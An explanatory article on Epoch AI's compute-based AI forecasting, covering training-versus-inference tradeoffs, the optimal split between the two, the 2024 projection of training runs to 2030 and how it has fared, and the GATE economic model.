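# Epoch AI on reasoning models, reinforcement learning and compute-based forecasting

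## Training and inference compute as substitutes, 2023–24

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that studies progress in artificial intelligence and forecasts it largely from trends in computing power. *Making sense of AI*, a statement of the institute's aims, describes it as "data-first." The institute publishes databases, formal reports and a weekly newsletter, *Gradient Updates*. The newsletter's pieces are shorter and more opinionated than the reports, and give their writers' views, not necessarily the institute's.

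"Compute" means computation, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Researchers measure a training run by the total number of FLOP it takes, which was about 3 × 10²³ for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. Because these totals grow quickly, researchers often count in orders of magnitude (OOM), or factors of ten, so two OOM are a factor of 100.

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict a large body of text and other data, split into small pieces called tokens. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and the training procedure adjusts it according to whether it succeeds. A reasoning model is a language model trained with RL to work through a long chain of thought before it answers. Training compute includes both pre-training and RL. Inference compute is the computation needed to run the finished model. It can refer to a single answer or to all users together, and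 the second amount can be billions of times the first. Training takes about 6 floating-point operations (FLOP) per token for each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and inference takes about 2.

### Three claims in one forecast

A compute-based forecast of AI combines claims about how fast compute will grow, how it will be divided and what returns it will bring. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* found that the training compute of leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year, and recommended that rate as the baseline for future growth. In 2026 Epoch AI still estimated that training compute for leading language models had grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. It listed xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run.

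The division claim is about how developers will split their compute between training and inference, and within training between pre-training and RL. The returns claim is about how much capability a given amount of compute will produce. Epoch AI's researchers knew before reasoning models appeared that training compute alone did not determine capability. Their *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* estimated that some techniques for improving a model after its main training gave gains equal to those from 5 to 20 times more training compute, at less than 1% of the cost.

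OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, called into question the claims about division and returns, but not the claim about growth. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (12 September 2024) reported that o1 improved steadily with more RL and with more time spent on each answer, and that the constraints on scaling this approach differed substantially from those on pre-training. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, the earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. Little of this improvement came from a larger training run. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, a 2025 Epoch AI newsletter piece, estimates that the extra training compute for OpenAI's early reasoning models was most likely under 20%. A forecast based on training compute alone would have predicted almost no change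 in capability.

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, and its results gave more reason to ask how compute would be divided between training and inference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports a test on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy. A preview version of o3 scored 75.7% at one setting and 87.5% with about 172 times as much inference compute. ARC Prize later estimated that the two settings cost $26 and $4,560 a puzzle, respectively. If customers would pay for such answers, inference could take up a larger share of the world's AI chips, and training runs might then grow more slowly than total compute.

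### The 2023 study of the tradeoff

Epoch AI had studied this exchange more than a year before o1. In *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, Villalobos (2023) and co-author David Atkinson examined how far a developer can trade training compute against compute per answer while holding a model's performance constant. For each technique, they measured a span of efficient exchange, the range within which saving one OOM of either kind of compute requires less than six additional OOM of the other.

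Overtraining is the simplest case. The Chinchilla scaling laws, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, give the model size and amount of text that make the best use of a fixed amount of training compute, in practice about 20 tokens per parameter. A developer can instead train a smaller model on much more text. Training then takes more compute than it needed to, but the model uses less compute for each token it generates. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that developers can trade up to 1.2 OOM more training compute for 0.7 OOM less inference compute this way. By the rule above, the model would be a fifth of the size, trained with 16 times the compute on about 80 times the text.

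Tree search comes from game-playing programs. Before each move, the program plays out many possible continuations and picks the move that does best, so a weak network with many playouts can match a strong network with few. The study found that tree search allowed 1.6 orders of magnitude (OOM) of training compute to be traded for 1.6 OOM of inference compute, though the size of this trade falls suddenly towards zero as the program approaches perfect play. Pruning removes the parameters that contribute least to a network, so extra training compute produces a model that needs less compute to run. It allowed a trade of about 1 OOM for 1 OOM, and slightly more for larger models.

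Repeated sampling is the technique with the widest range. A model that solves a problem with probability p on one attempt solves it at least once in k attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

so a success rate of 1% per attempt becomes 63% over 100 attempts and more than 99.99% over 1,000. This helps only if someone can pick out the right answer. Where checking is expensive, the study found that 1.45 OOM more inference could replace 1 OOM of training. Where it is cheap, as with a program that must pass automatic tests or a formal proof that a computer can verify, a developer could usefully spend 6 OOM more on inference and save 3 OOM of training: a million times the computation per problem, for a model that took a thousandth of the computation to train. Villalobos and Atkinson expected few economically important tasks to be like this, and named hacking and chip design as possible exceptions.

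They gave no figure for chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps. At the time, a user could choose whether to ask for the steps but could not adjust how much reasoning the model did.

Their rule of thumb was that each technique saves around 1 OOM of one kind of compute in exchange for somewhat more than 1 OOM of the other. Overtraining and pruning combine poorly because both leave the model with fewer parameters, while overtraining and tree search combine well. Given these limits, the two authors expected combinations to save at most 2 to 3 OOM, except on tasks where answers are easy to check.

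Later work supports one such combination. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) chose model size, amount of training text and number of samples together, under separate compute budgets for training and inference. A smaller model is weaker on each attempt but can make more attempts with the same inference compute. In their fits, the extra attempts more than made up for this weakness, and the best models were much smaller and more overtrained than the Chinchilla recipe recommends. The researchers then trained such models and confirmed the advantage. However, all their models had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were simple, so the result is only suggestive for the largest systems.

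### How far the study anticipated o1

Villalobos and Atkinson also considered where the models of 2023 stood on these curves. Producing one token with GPT-3 takes about a trillionth of the compute used to train it. But if 300 million people each sent one query of 1,000 tokens a day, a year of inference would take about ten times the compute needed to train a model of that size by the Chinchilla recipe. A company with that many users has good reason to limit the compute used for each answer. They therefore expected that stronger versions of deployed models, using more inference compute, were possible for internal use or for a few customers. On some tasks these might perform like models trained with 100 times as much compute, roughly the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

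This forecast was right on its main point. Using more computation to produce answers did add capability that would otherwise have needed a much larger training run, and performance improved greatly in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. OpenAI reported that repeated sampling raised o1's score on the AIME from 74% with one attempt to 83% with a majority vote among 64 attempts, and to 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. A version with further training in programming scored 213 points on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics with the permitted 50 submissions per problem, and 362, above the gold-medal threshold, with 10,000.

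The study did not foresee the role of training. It treated inference techniques as additions to a finished model, and it could not measure the effect of chain of thought, the technique that turned out to matter most. RL made the model itself better at using a long chain of thought. The newsletter piece from Epoch AI estimates that o1's gain over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, was equivalent to about nine times more pre-training compute. It also infers from two of Anthropic's Claude models that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally. The piece calls these estimates highly uncertain, with a range of 1 to 100 times for the Claude models. Still, if the even split is roughly right, the 2023 tradeoff between training and inference compute accounts for only about half of the gain. The rest would come from reasoning training,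 which took little compute and reduced the amount of other compute needed to reach a given level of performance.

The expectation about access was less accurate. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in ChatGPT the day it announced the model, so a model with high inference costs reached the mass market immediately. The expensive setting of o3 is closer to what Villalobos and Atkinson expected.

The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that it is hard to tell how much of o3's ARC-AGI score came from better training and how much from using more compute on each puzzle. The compute axis on OpenAI's charts is logarithmic, so a straight line means that each further gain of the same size multiplies the compute required. Nobody had tested o1 and o3 on ARC-AGI at the same inference cost, and o3's high-compute setting used more than 1,000 times as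 much compute as o1's low-compute setting. OpenAI had also trained the o3 preview on some of the benchmark's public puzzles, and ARC Prize later added that the released o3 was a different version.

### Why the cheapest split is near equal

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, used the tradeoff in 2024 to predict how AI companies would divide their compute between training and inference. He began by observing that the two seemed to take about the same amount of compute, when one might have expected either to be much larger. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, which is about 36 trillion a year. Developers at the time used on the order of 10 trillion tokens to train a model, and each token takes about three times as much compute in training as in inference. Erdil explains the similarity in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating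 Compute Between Inference and Training*.

Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute to train a model and 100 to run it for users. If a tenfold increase in training compute allows a tenfold cut in inference compute with no noticeable difference to users, the company can use 10 units for each, reducing the total from 101 to 20. A company that uses 100 units for training and 1 for inference can save the same amount by making the opposite trade. Trading at this rate can reduce the total unless training and inference compute are already equal.

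The general result allows for an uneven exchange. Let β OOM of training compute trade for α OOM of inference compute at constant performance. Let T be the training compute and I the total inference compute at the cheapest allocation. For any small number t, a developer who moves along the tradeoff to

training 10^(−βt) · T and inference 10^(αt) · I

gives users the same performance. The total cost is

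C(t) = 10^(−βt) · T + 10^(αt) · I

and its derivative is

C′(t) = ln 10 · (α · 10^(αt) · I − β · 10^(−βt) · T).

Since T and I are already the cheapest pair, the derivative must be zero at t = 0. That gives αI = βT, and so

T / (T + I) = α / (α + β).

The optimal share of compute for training is α/(α + β), and the rest goes to inference. In Erdil's worked example, 1 OOM of training compute trades for 2 OOM of inference compute, and there are 300 units to divide. Starting from an equal split of 150 and 150, raising training by 0.1 OOM and cutting inference by 0.2 OOM keeps performance the same but lowers the total to about 283 units, so the equal split was wasteful. Starting from the optimal split of 200 for training and 100 for inference, the same step raises the total to about 315.

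The formula gives the following shares when applied to the spans from the 2023 study.

| Technique | Training compute, OOM (β) | Inference compute, OOM (α) | Training's share of the cheapest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 1.2 | 0.7 | 37% |
| Tree search | 1.6 | 1.6 | 50% |
| Pruning | about 1 | about 1 | about 50% |
| Repeated sampling, expensive checks | 1 | 1.45 | 59% |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checks | 3 | 6 | 67% |

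At the rate in the last row, each OOM added to training saves two OOM of inference, so training is the better purchase, even though easy checks are what make heavy sampling worthwhile. The narrowness of the range matters more for forecasting. Spending on one kind of compute would exceed spending on the other tenfold only if the exchange rate were worse than ten to one, and none of the measured techniques comes near that.

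These shares are also approximate because the spans describe the whole length of a tradeoff, while the proof depends only on the exchange rate at a company's current position. The result therefore doesn't require the tradeoff to extend over many OOM. But the rate worsens towards either end of a span, and at the study's cut-off of six to one, training's share could be as low as 14% or as high as 86%.

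The result fails when the tradeoffs, in Erdil's phrase, "run out of steam". A company may have made its model as small as it usefully can and applied every other method of saving inference compute, yet still use most of its compute to serve users. More training would then save nothing, so the company would have no reason to bring the two budgets closer together. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* later restated the limit, saying that the tradeoff often works over a few orders of magnitude, with diminishing returns outside that range. Erdil also assumed that developers know in advance how much use their models will get, and he set aside the tighter memory limits on inference and the falling price of compute over a model's life. He judged that none of these would change the basic picture. Epoch AI relied on near-equal spending that August when it projected the size of training runs to 2030,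 and Matthew Barnett did so again in early 2025 to argue that compute trends would hold.

### A check against reasoning models

This rule of thumb came from models that predate o1. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, August 2026) compared it with newer data. The paper was a fellowship project with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and does not necessarily reflect the institute's view. The team had proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Such a limit would be less effective if developers could make up for less training with more inference.

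Ruiloba Portilla matched public test results from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. He grouped the runs into bands by training compute and by the number of tokens the models produced, and averaged the ten best scores in each combination of bands. He then estimated how many tokens models in each training band needed to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. He gives the difference as 1.4 OOM and concludes that it agrees with Villalobos and Atkinson. His two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.16 OOM, but either figure fits "somewhat more than 1 OOM".

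The agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence. It rests on one score on one benchmark, and most of the training figures for closed models are estimates. The bands also mix models of different dates and designs, so a difference between two bands may reflect better algorithms as well as more compute. Finally, the 14-fold figure counts tokens rather than FLOP. If the models with a tenth of the training compute had about a third of the parameters, as the Chinchilla recipe implies, each of their tokens would take a third as much compute, and the extra inference compute would be closer to 5 times than 14.

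A cleaner comparison in the same work suggests that no single rate applies to all tasks. OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day, and the larger used about nine times as much training compute. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from additional tokens as the smaller model, but on tau2-bench the smaller model gained more.

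Ruiloba Portilla also found that scores level off beyond a certain number of tokens in every period he examined. Two months earlier, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) showed that where they level off depends partly on how the test is run. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, gave models 10 to 1,000 times the usual token budgets and let them submit answers repeatedly, in some runs telling them whether each answer was correct. On several benchmarks, including FrontierMath's research-level problems, scores kept rising well past the usual budgets, and newer models generally scored higher at the large budgets than older ones. Ruiloba Portilla's data exclude this kind of repeated sampling, for which the 2023 study had found by far the longest tradeoff.

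## The August 2024 projection to 2030 and its record since

In August 2024, a few weeks before OpenAI announced o1, Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* The largest training runs at the time took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and they had been growing about 4× a year. Six more years of that growth gives

5 × 10²⁵ × 4⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 with around 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 with around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would therefore use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

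The researchers concluded that supply constraints would probably allow such a run by 2030. They estimated that the chips would cost around $200 billion, but left open whether any company would spend that much. They wrote that progress "might" match the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but did not forecast how the resulting model would perform on any particular task.

### Four limits on a training run

The researchers thought four things were most likely to stop the growth: electric power, chips, data and latency, meaning the delays that adding chips cannot remove. For each, they estimated the largest training run it would allow in 2030, as a range with an 80% chance of containing the true value. They assumed a run would last two to nine months and that one company could obtain only 10% to 40% of the chips or power available for AI. They measured chips in H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia chip that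 was then standard.

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. With cooling and other equipment, these needed about 27 MW. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. The researchers expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would use about 200 times as much power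 as Llama's, or 6 GW, compared with about 1 GW for a large aluminium smelter.

The researchers expected American data centers to grow from about 40 GW of capacity to 90 GW, with 60 GW going to uses other than AI. The company with the largest share might have a third of the remaining 30 GW and use 80% of that for one run, or about 8 GW. This is only a little more than the 6 GW required, and more than any single site was likely to provide. The company would have to spread the run over several sites, which the researchers thought practical because data centers need to exchange results only once per batch of training data.

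The run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalent chips for six months. The researchers' median projection was that 100 million would be available for training, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. They expected chip output to depend mainly on the production of high-bandwidth memory and the packaging that joins this memory to the processor, and they projected that the number of chips would grow by 30% to 100% a year.

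The estimate for data had the widest range. The largest known training sets contained about 15 trillion tokens, and the indexed web about 500 trillion. By the Chinchilla recipe, 500 trillion tokens would suit a 25-trillion-parameter model trained with about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, so text alone would not be enough. Images and video could make up the difference, but nobody knew how much a model would learn from them. The researchers guessed that each image or second of video was worth between 2 and 290 tokens of text.

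Latency was the most distant limit. A model must process each batch in sequence, one layer at a time, and enlarging batches beyond a certain size adds little to learning. Past some scale, a run could not finish in nine months even with unlimited chips.

The researchers expected power to limit training runs first and chip supply second, but thought power might be easier to expand. Developers can build gas and solar plants in under two years, and the power supply for a run in 2030 would cost about 40% as much as its chips. Their main doubt was the grid, since new transmission lines take about ten years to complete, so they assumed only the growth that utilities and independent analysts had forecast.

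### How the projection treated inference

The 80% in the power estimate, which the researchers also used for chips, rests on the rule of near-equal spending on training and inference. Suppose a company uses one unit of compute for each in 2029. If training grows 4×, the company uses four units in 2030 to train its next model. Meanwhile it still serves users with the 2029 model, which takes one unit. Training's share in 2030 is then

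4 / (4 + 1) = 80%.

Appendix B of the report assigns one-quarter of the 2030 compute to running the 2029 models and three-quarters to training new ones, but then gives the shares as 20% and 80%. The first split would be right if total compute, rather than training compute, were four times the 2029 training figure. The error hardly matters, because a training share of 75% would make the largest run only about 6% smaller.

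The assumed delay of a year between training a model and serving it matters more. If a company splits its compute equally between the two in the same year, training gets only half. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Still, a 50% share for training would reduce the largest possible run by less than 40%, which is small compared with ranges that span more than a factor of ten.

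The 2024 report also considered inference as a way to produce training data. A developer would use an existing model to write the text on which to train a larger one. To estimate the cost, the researchers took a generator with N parameters and a new model trained with ten times as much compute. By the Chinchilla recipe, the new model would have √10 times as many parameters. The generator's ordinary output would be too weak to teach it. But from earlier research they took the estimate that chain of thought gives a compute-equivalent gain of 10×, meaning that it improves answers as much as ten times more training compute would, for ten times the inference cost. For each token of training data, the costs are

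generating it: 10 × 2N = 20N FLOP

training on it: 6 × √10 × N ≈ 19N FLOP.

Generating the data would therefore take about as much compute as training on it, so a model trained on synthetic data would need about twice as much compute in total as one trained on natural data.

This was close to the reasoning training that OpenAI announced weeks later. The researchers observed that checking an answer is often easier than producing one, especially in programming and mathematics. A developer could therefore use a model to generate many solutions, check them automatically and train on the good ones. Reasoning training also uses long chains of thought and automatic checks. The main difference is that the 2024 proposal was to have one model write pre-training data for a larger successor, whereas in RL a model learns from its own attempts.

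The researchers still left synthetic data out of their estimates. Nobody had shown that it worked for pre-training at the largest scale, and models trained too heavily on the output of other models can get worse. When the generated data cannot be checked perfectly, extra compute may also soon stop improving it. The omission made little difference to the headline figure, because synthetic data would have raised the limit on data, which was not the tightest limit, while adding to the demand for chips and power. If generating the data counts towards a total of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, only about 10²⁹ would be left for training the model.

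### What the September 2025 report changed

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, appeared in September 2025, a year after reasoning models became available. It kept the 2024 projection's growth rate, stating that training compute had grown 4–5× a year since 2010 and would probably continue at a similar pace. The largest models of 2030 would then have about 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that would be 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, somewhat more than the 2024 figure.

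In 2024 the researchers said that growth could continue, but they now predicted that it probably would, as long as investment kept pace. They also extrapolated from test results to forecast what AI would be able to do in software, mathematics and biology.

Epoch AI expected larger inference budgets to be another important source of improvement and "unlikely to interfere" with growth in training. They reasoned that a more capable model does more with a given amount of inference, so companies would want to increase both. They also expected the compute used to run a model over its lifetime to be comparable to the compute used to train it. This repeats the equal-spending argument without new evidence from reasoning models.

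The 2025 report reversed the earlier caution about data. The researchers thought developers might exhaust public text before 2027, but counted on synthetic data, particularly for reasoning training, to keep training runs growing.

Two other findings in the 2025 report make the original projection harder to reach. The first is tentative evidence that training runs might stop getting longer, with recent frontier runs reported at around two months. The 2024 power estimate was based on runs becoming three times as long. Without that increase, the power needed for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would rise from 6 GW to about 17 GW, twice the central estimate of what one company could obtain. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI attributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs and warned that growth could slow after 2027, once making runs even longer is no longer worthwhile.

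The researchers also expected the stock of chips to grow only 2.3× a year. They explained that a frontier run used about 2.5% of installed capacity while it lasted, so the compute used per run could grow faster than the stock. But if runs stay the same length, five years of 4× annual growth would raise that share to about 40%, and 5× annual growth would raise it above 100%. The 2024 projection had allowed a single run about 26%.

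### Why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5

Later that month, Epoch AI's newsletter piece *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year. GPT-5 broke the pattern of earlier GPT models, in which OpenAI had increased training compute by around 100× with each whole-numbered generation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue this pattern.

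The explanation is post-training, the stage after pre-training, which includes RL. Most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. As an illustration, the newsletter gave figures of $200 million for pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million for post-training it. It estimated that with the new reasoning techniques, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could achieve the same overall performance, a saving of about tenfold. These figures are rough and based on limited data, and the saving varies by task.

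OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. The writers thought this would have taken too many experiments and too much training data that OpenAI did not yet have, at a time when Anthropic's models were doing better at programming. OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so although GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, the whole effort behind it probably took more compute.

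GPT-5 was part of a wider slowdown in the growth of training compute. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times its training compute, whereas growth of 4× a year would have meant 32 times. Some very large models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, kept raising the record for the largest run but were not clearly better than smaller competitors. A forecast of the largest run had therefore become a poor guide to the training compute of the best model.

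The writers expected this to be temporary because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total budget. After that, developers could not increase it much without larger runs. They predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless shortages of good data or RL tasks prevented this. OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models, but the public figures do not show whether the prediction was right. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run.

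### The fourfold trend by late 2026

For single runs, the public record supports the trend only up to mid-2025. Growth of 4× a year from the 2024 starting point would have put the largest run at about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP by then, and Grok 4 used more than twice that. Staying on the trend at the end of 2026 would require a run of a little over 10²⁷ FLOP. A developer may well have completed one, but no confirmed figure shows it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave fivefold annual growth in November 2026, but that figure is an average since 2020 and might not reflect a recent slowdown.

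Epoch AI has had little data on the training of closed models since early 2025 because developers have disclosed little. Where there is too little information, it has estimated training compute from a model's test scores. These estimates are useful for rough lists of large models, but they are based on an assumed relation between compute and capability, so they cannot show whether compute has kept pace with capability.

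Enough hardware exists for a run of this size, so a shortage would not explain its absence. The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. With 8-bit arithmetic and the 40% utilization that the 2024 researchers assumed, the whole site could perform about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, almost 20 times Grok 4's total. But Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3× a year. Runs that grow 4× a year must therefore eventually last longer or use several sites.

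OpenAI's total compute did grow at the fourfold rate through 2025. The company reported that its data centers' power capacity rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Allowing for better chips, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in each of the two years, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. Meanwhile, OpenAI's newest flagship model took less training compute than the one before.

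The world's total has grown more slowly, roughly tripling in 2025. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. They saw signs of a further slowdown, but these were not statistically significant. The 2.5× rate is for new chips, whereas the 2.3× in the 2025 report was for all chips in use. It falls within the range of the 2024 projection, in which 30% to 100% annual growth in the number of chips and an assumed 44% annual gain in performance per chip imply that new computing power grows 1.9× to 2.9× a year.

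A leading company's compute can grow faster than the industry's only until the company uses most of the world's chips. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If their combined share starts at 20% and their compute grows 4× a year while the world total grows 3×, their share reaches about 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five. After that, fourfold growth would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which You thought possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. On this view, the trend could end because of limits on investment, which the 2024 researchers had set aside, before it reached any of their four physical limits.

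## Early 2025: the case that compute trends would hold, and the GATE model

By early 2025 it was clear that RL could make language models much better at reasoning, but it was unclear where AI companies would use their additional compute. Toby Ord and Matthew Barnett, who was then a researcher at Epoch AI, reached different conclusions on this question within a few weeks of each other. In March, Epoch AI released GATE, an economic model in which training and inference compute together automate work.

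### Two possible shifts

Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) began with press reports that AI companies had gained little from pre-training models much larger than GPT-4, perhaps because the companies lacked good data. If pre-training stopped growing, inference might grow instead.

Companies might use the additional inference to serve customers. Until then, language models had been like software, with a high development cost and a low cost for each further user, which favours a few large companies that can spread the development cost over many customers. If each answer took 100 times as much compute, the cost of serving users would matter more, and smaller companies might find it easier to compete. The chips available at release could also run only 1% as many copies of a new model. Laws that apply above a certain amount of training compute would be less effective,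 because a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP if it used 10,000 times more inference.

Companies might instead use the inference themselves to produce training data. The simplest version is to generate synthetic pre-training data, which Epoch AI had considered in 2024. Ord also described a faster process, taken from DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. A network suggested moves, and a search that called the network thousands of times found better ones. Training then taught the network to predict the search's results, and the improved network guided the next round of search. Within three days, the program won all 100 games against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Ord thought a similar loop might improve language models very quickly, but warned that it could stall early or need years of engineering.

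### Barnett's argument for continuity

Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* (2025) that a large, lasting shift in either direction was unlikely. His reasoning runs as follows:

1. Villalobos and Atkinson had identified five ways to exchange training compute for inference compute.
2. For these techniques, according to Erdil's analysis, a company does best to spend similar amounts on developing models and on serving users.
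3. None of the earlier techniques caused a major change in that balance.
4. Reasoning models offer the same kind of exchange, so in the absence of strong evidence they will probably not cause one either.

If this is right, AI companies keep their business model of high development costs and low costs per user, and compute continues to grow much as before. Barnett saw some truth in both of Ord's possibilities. Longer thinking makes it worth spending more per user, while using a model's reasoning as training data makes it worth spending more on development. He guessed that these effects would roughly cancel, but called the guess speculative and the data on reasoning models "currently very limited."

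Ord's own cost estimates give some support to the idea of balance. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens that gives d answers of I tokens each, he approximates lifetime compute, leaving out constants, as

ND + post-training + dNI.

With 10¹² parameters, 10¹³ training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer, inference uses more compute than pre-training after about 10 billion answers. Once inference makes up most of the total compute, ten times more pre-training compute raises the total only about threefold, because the best model for that budget has about three times as many parameters. Ten times more inference per answer raises it almost tenfold. When pre-training makes up most of the total, scaling up inference adds less compute than scaling up pre-training. Ord concluded that companies have some incentive to keep the two in balance.

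The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether more pre-training still improves models. If data shortages prevent that, the tradeoff ends and the argument for equal spending no longer applies. Barnett inferred from the history of a few earlier techniques that pre-training could continue to grow, but he did not show it.

Barnett also applies Erdil's result loosely. Erdil compared training a model with using it, whereas Barnett compared all development with all service to users. Development includes experiments and models that a company never releases. These may lead to better methods later, but there is no measured rate at which they replace inference, so the proof gives no reason to expect the two totals to match.

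### How OpenAI divided its compute

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $5 billion going to R&D and $2 billion to inference for users. Most of the R&D compute went to experiments and other research, not to the final training runs of released models. R&D's share of compute spending fell from around 70% in 2024 to around 50% in 2025.

This shift towards serving users made the two amounts more equal, and neither was far larger than the other in either year, so Barnett's prediction about the balance has held so far. The evidence is limited, since it covers one company for two years and the two estimates may not be strictly comparable. It also cannot show how much compute moved into producing training data, because the attempts a model generates during RL count as R&D. Barnett's expectation that compute trends would continue has a mixed record.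 OpenAI's total compute quadrupled in 2025, but GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

Later work at Epoch AI measured how much inference the world's chips could support. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla (2026) supposed that all of Nvidia's Blackwell chips ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. They estimated that the chips could generate about 20 billion tokens a second, or more than two for every person on Earth. This is an estimate of capacity. Companies also need chips for R&D, and the figure does not show what share they use to serve customers.

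Barnett also gave a 3 in 5 chance that by the end of 2027 an AI working alone could prove or disprove an arbitrary mathematical statement within 30 days, with a higher average success rate than any individual mathematician. Two later proofs suggest that this forecast was, if anything, cautious. OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, as Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). However, Alpöge guided part of the work, and two proofs do not establish an average success rate.

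### The loop in GATE

Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) describe the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model in *GATE*. Barnett was one of the six main contributors. In the model, investment buys chips and pays for research that improves both chips and algorithms. This builds a stock of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. Some of this compute trains AI systems and the rest runs them. Training and inference together determine which tasks AI can do, and inference also determines how many "digital workers" are available for each task. These workers raise economic output, part of which funds further investment.

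An imaginary planner makes all the decisions in the model. Each year it divides output between consumption and several kinds of investment, and divides compute between training and inference, to maximize a typical household's benefit from consumption over time. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance exactly how automation will proceed.

GATE treats training as one continuous run. If C is the effective compute accumulated in that run, the most demanding tasks that AI can do are those that would otherwise need a run of size

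C × ι^(1/m),

where ι (iota) is the largest useful increase in inference per task and m is the number of OOM of inference that replace one OOM of training. The defaults below are the ones that matter most for the tradeoff.

| Quantity | Default | Range users can choose |
|---|---|---|
| OOM of inference per OOM of training (m) | 2 | 1 to 4 |
| Largest increase in inference (ι) | 10⁵ | 10³ to 10⁷ |
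| Effective FLOP needed to automate all tasks | 10^36.5 | 10³³ to 10⁴¹ |
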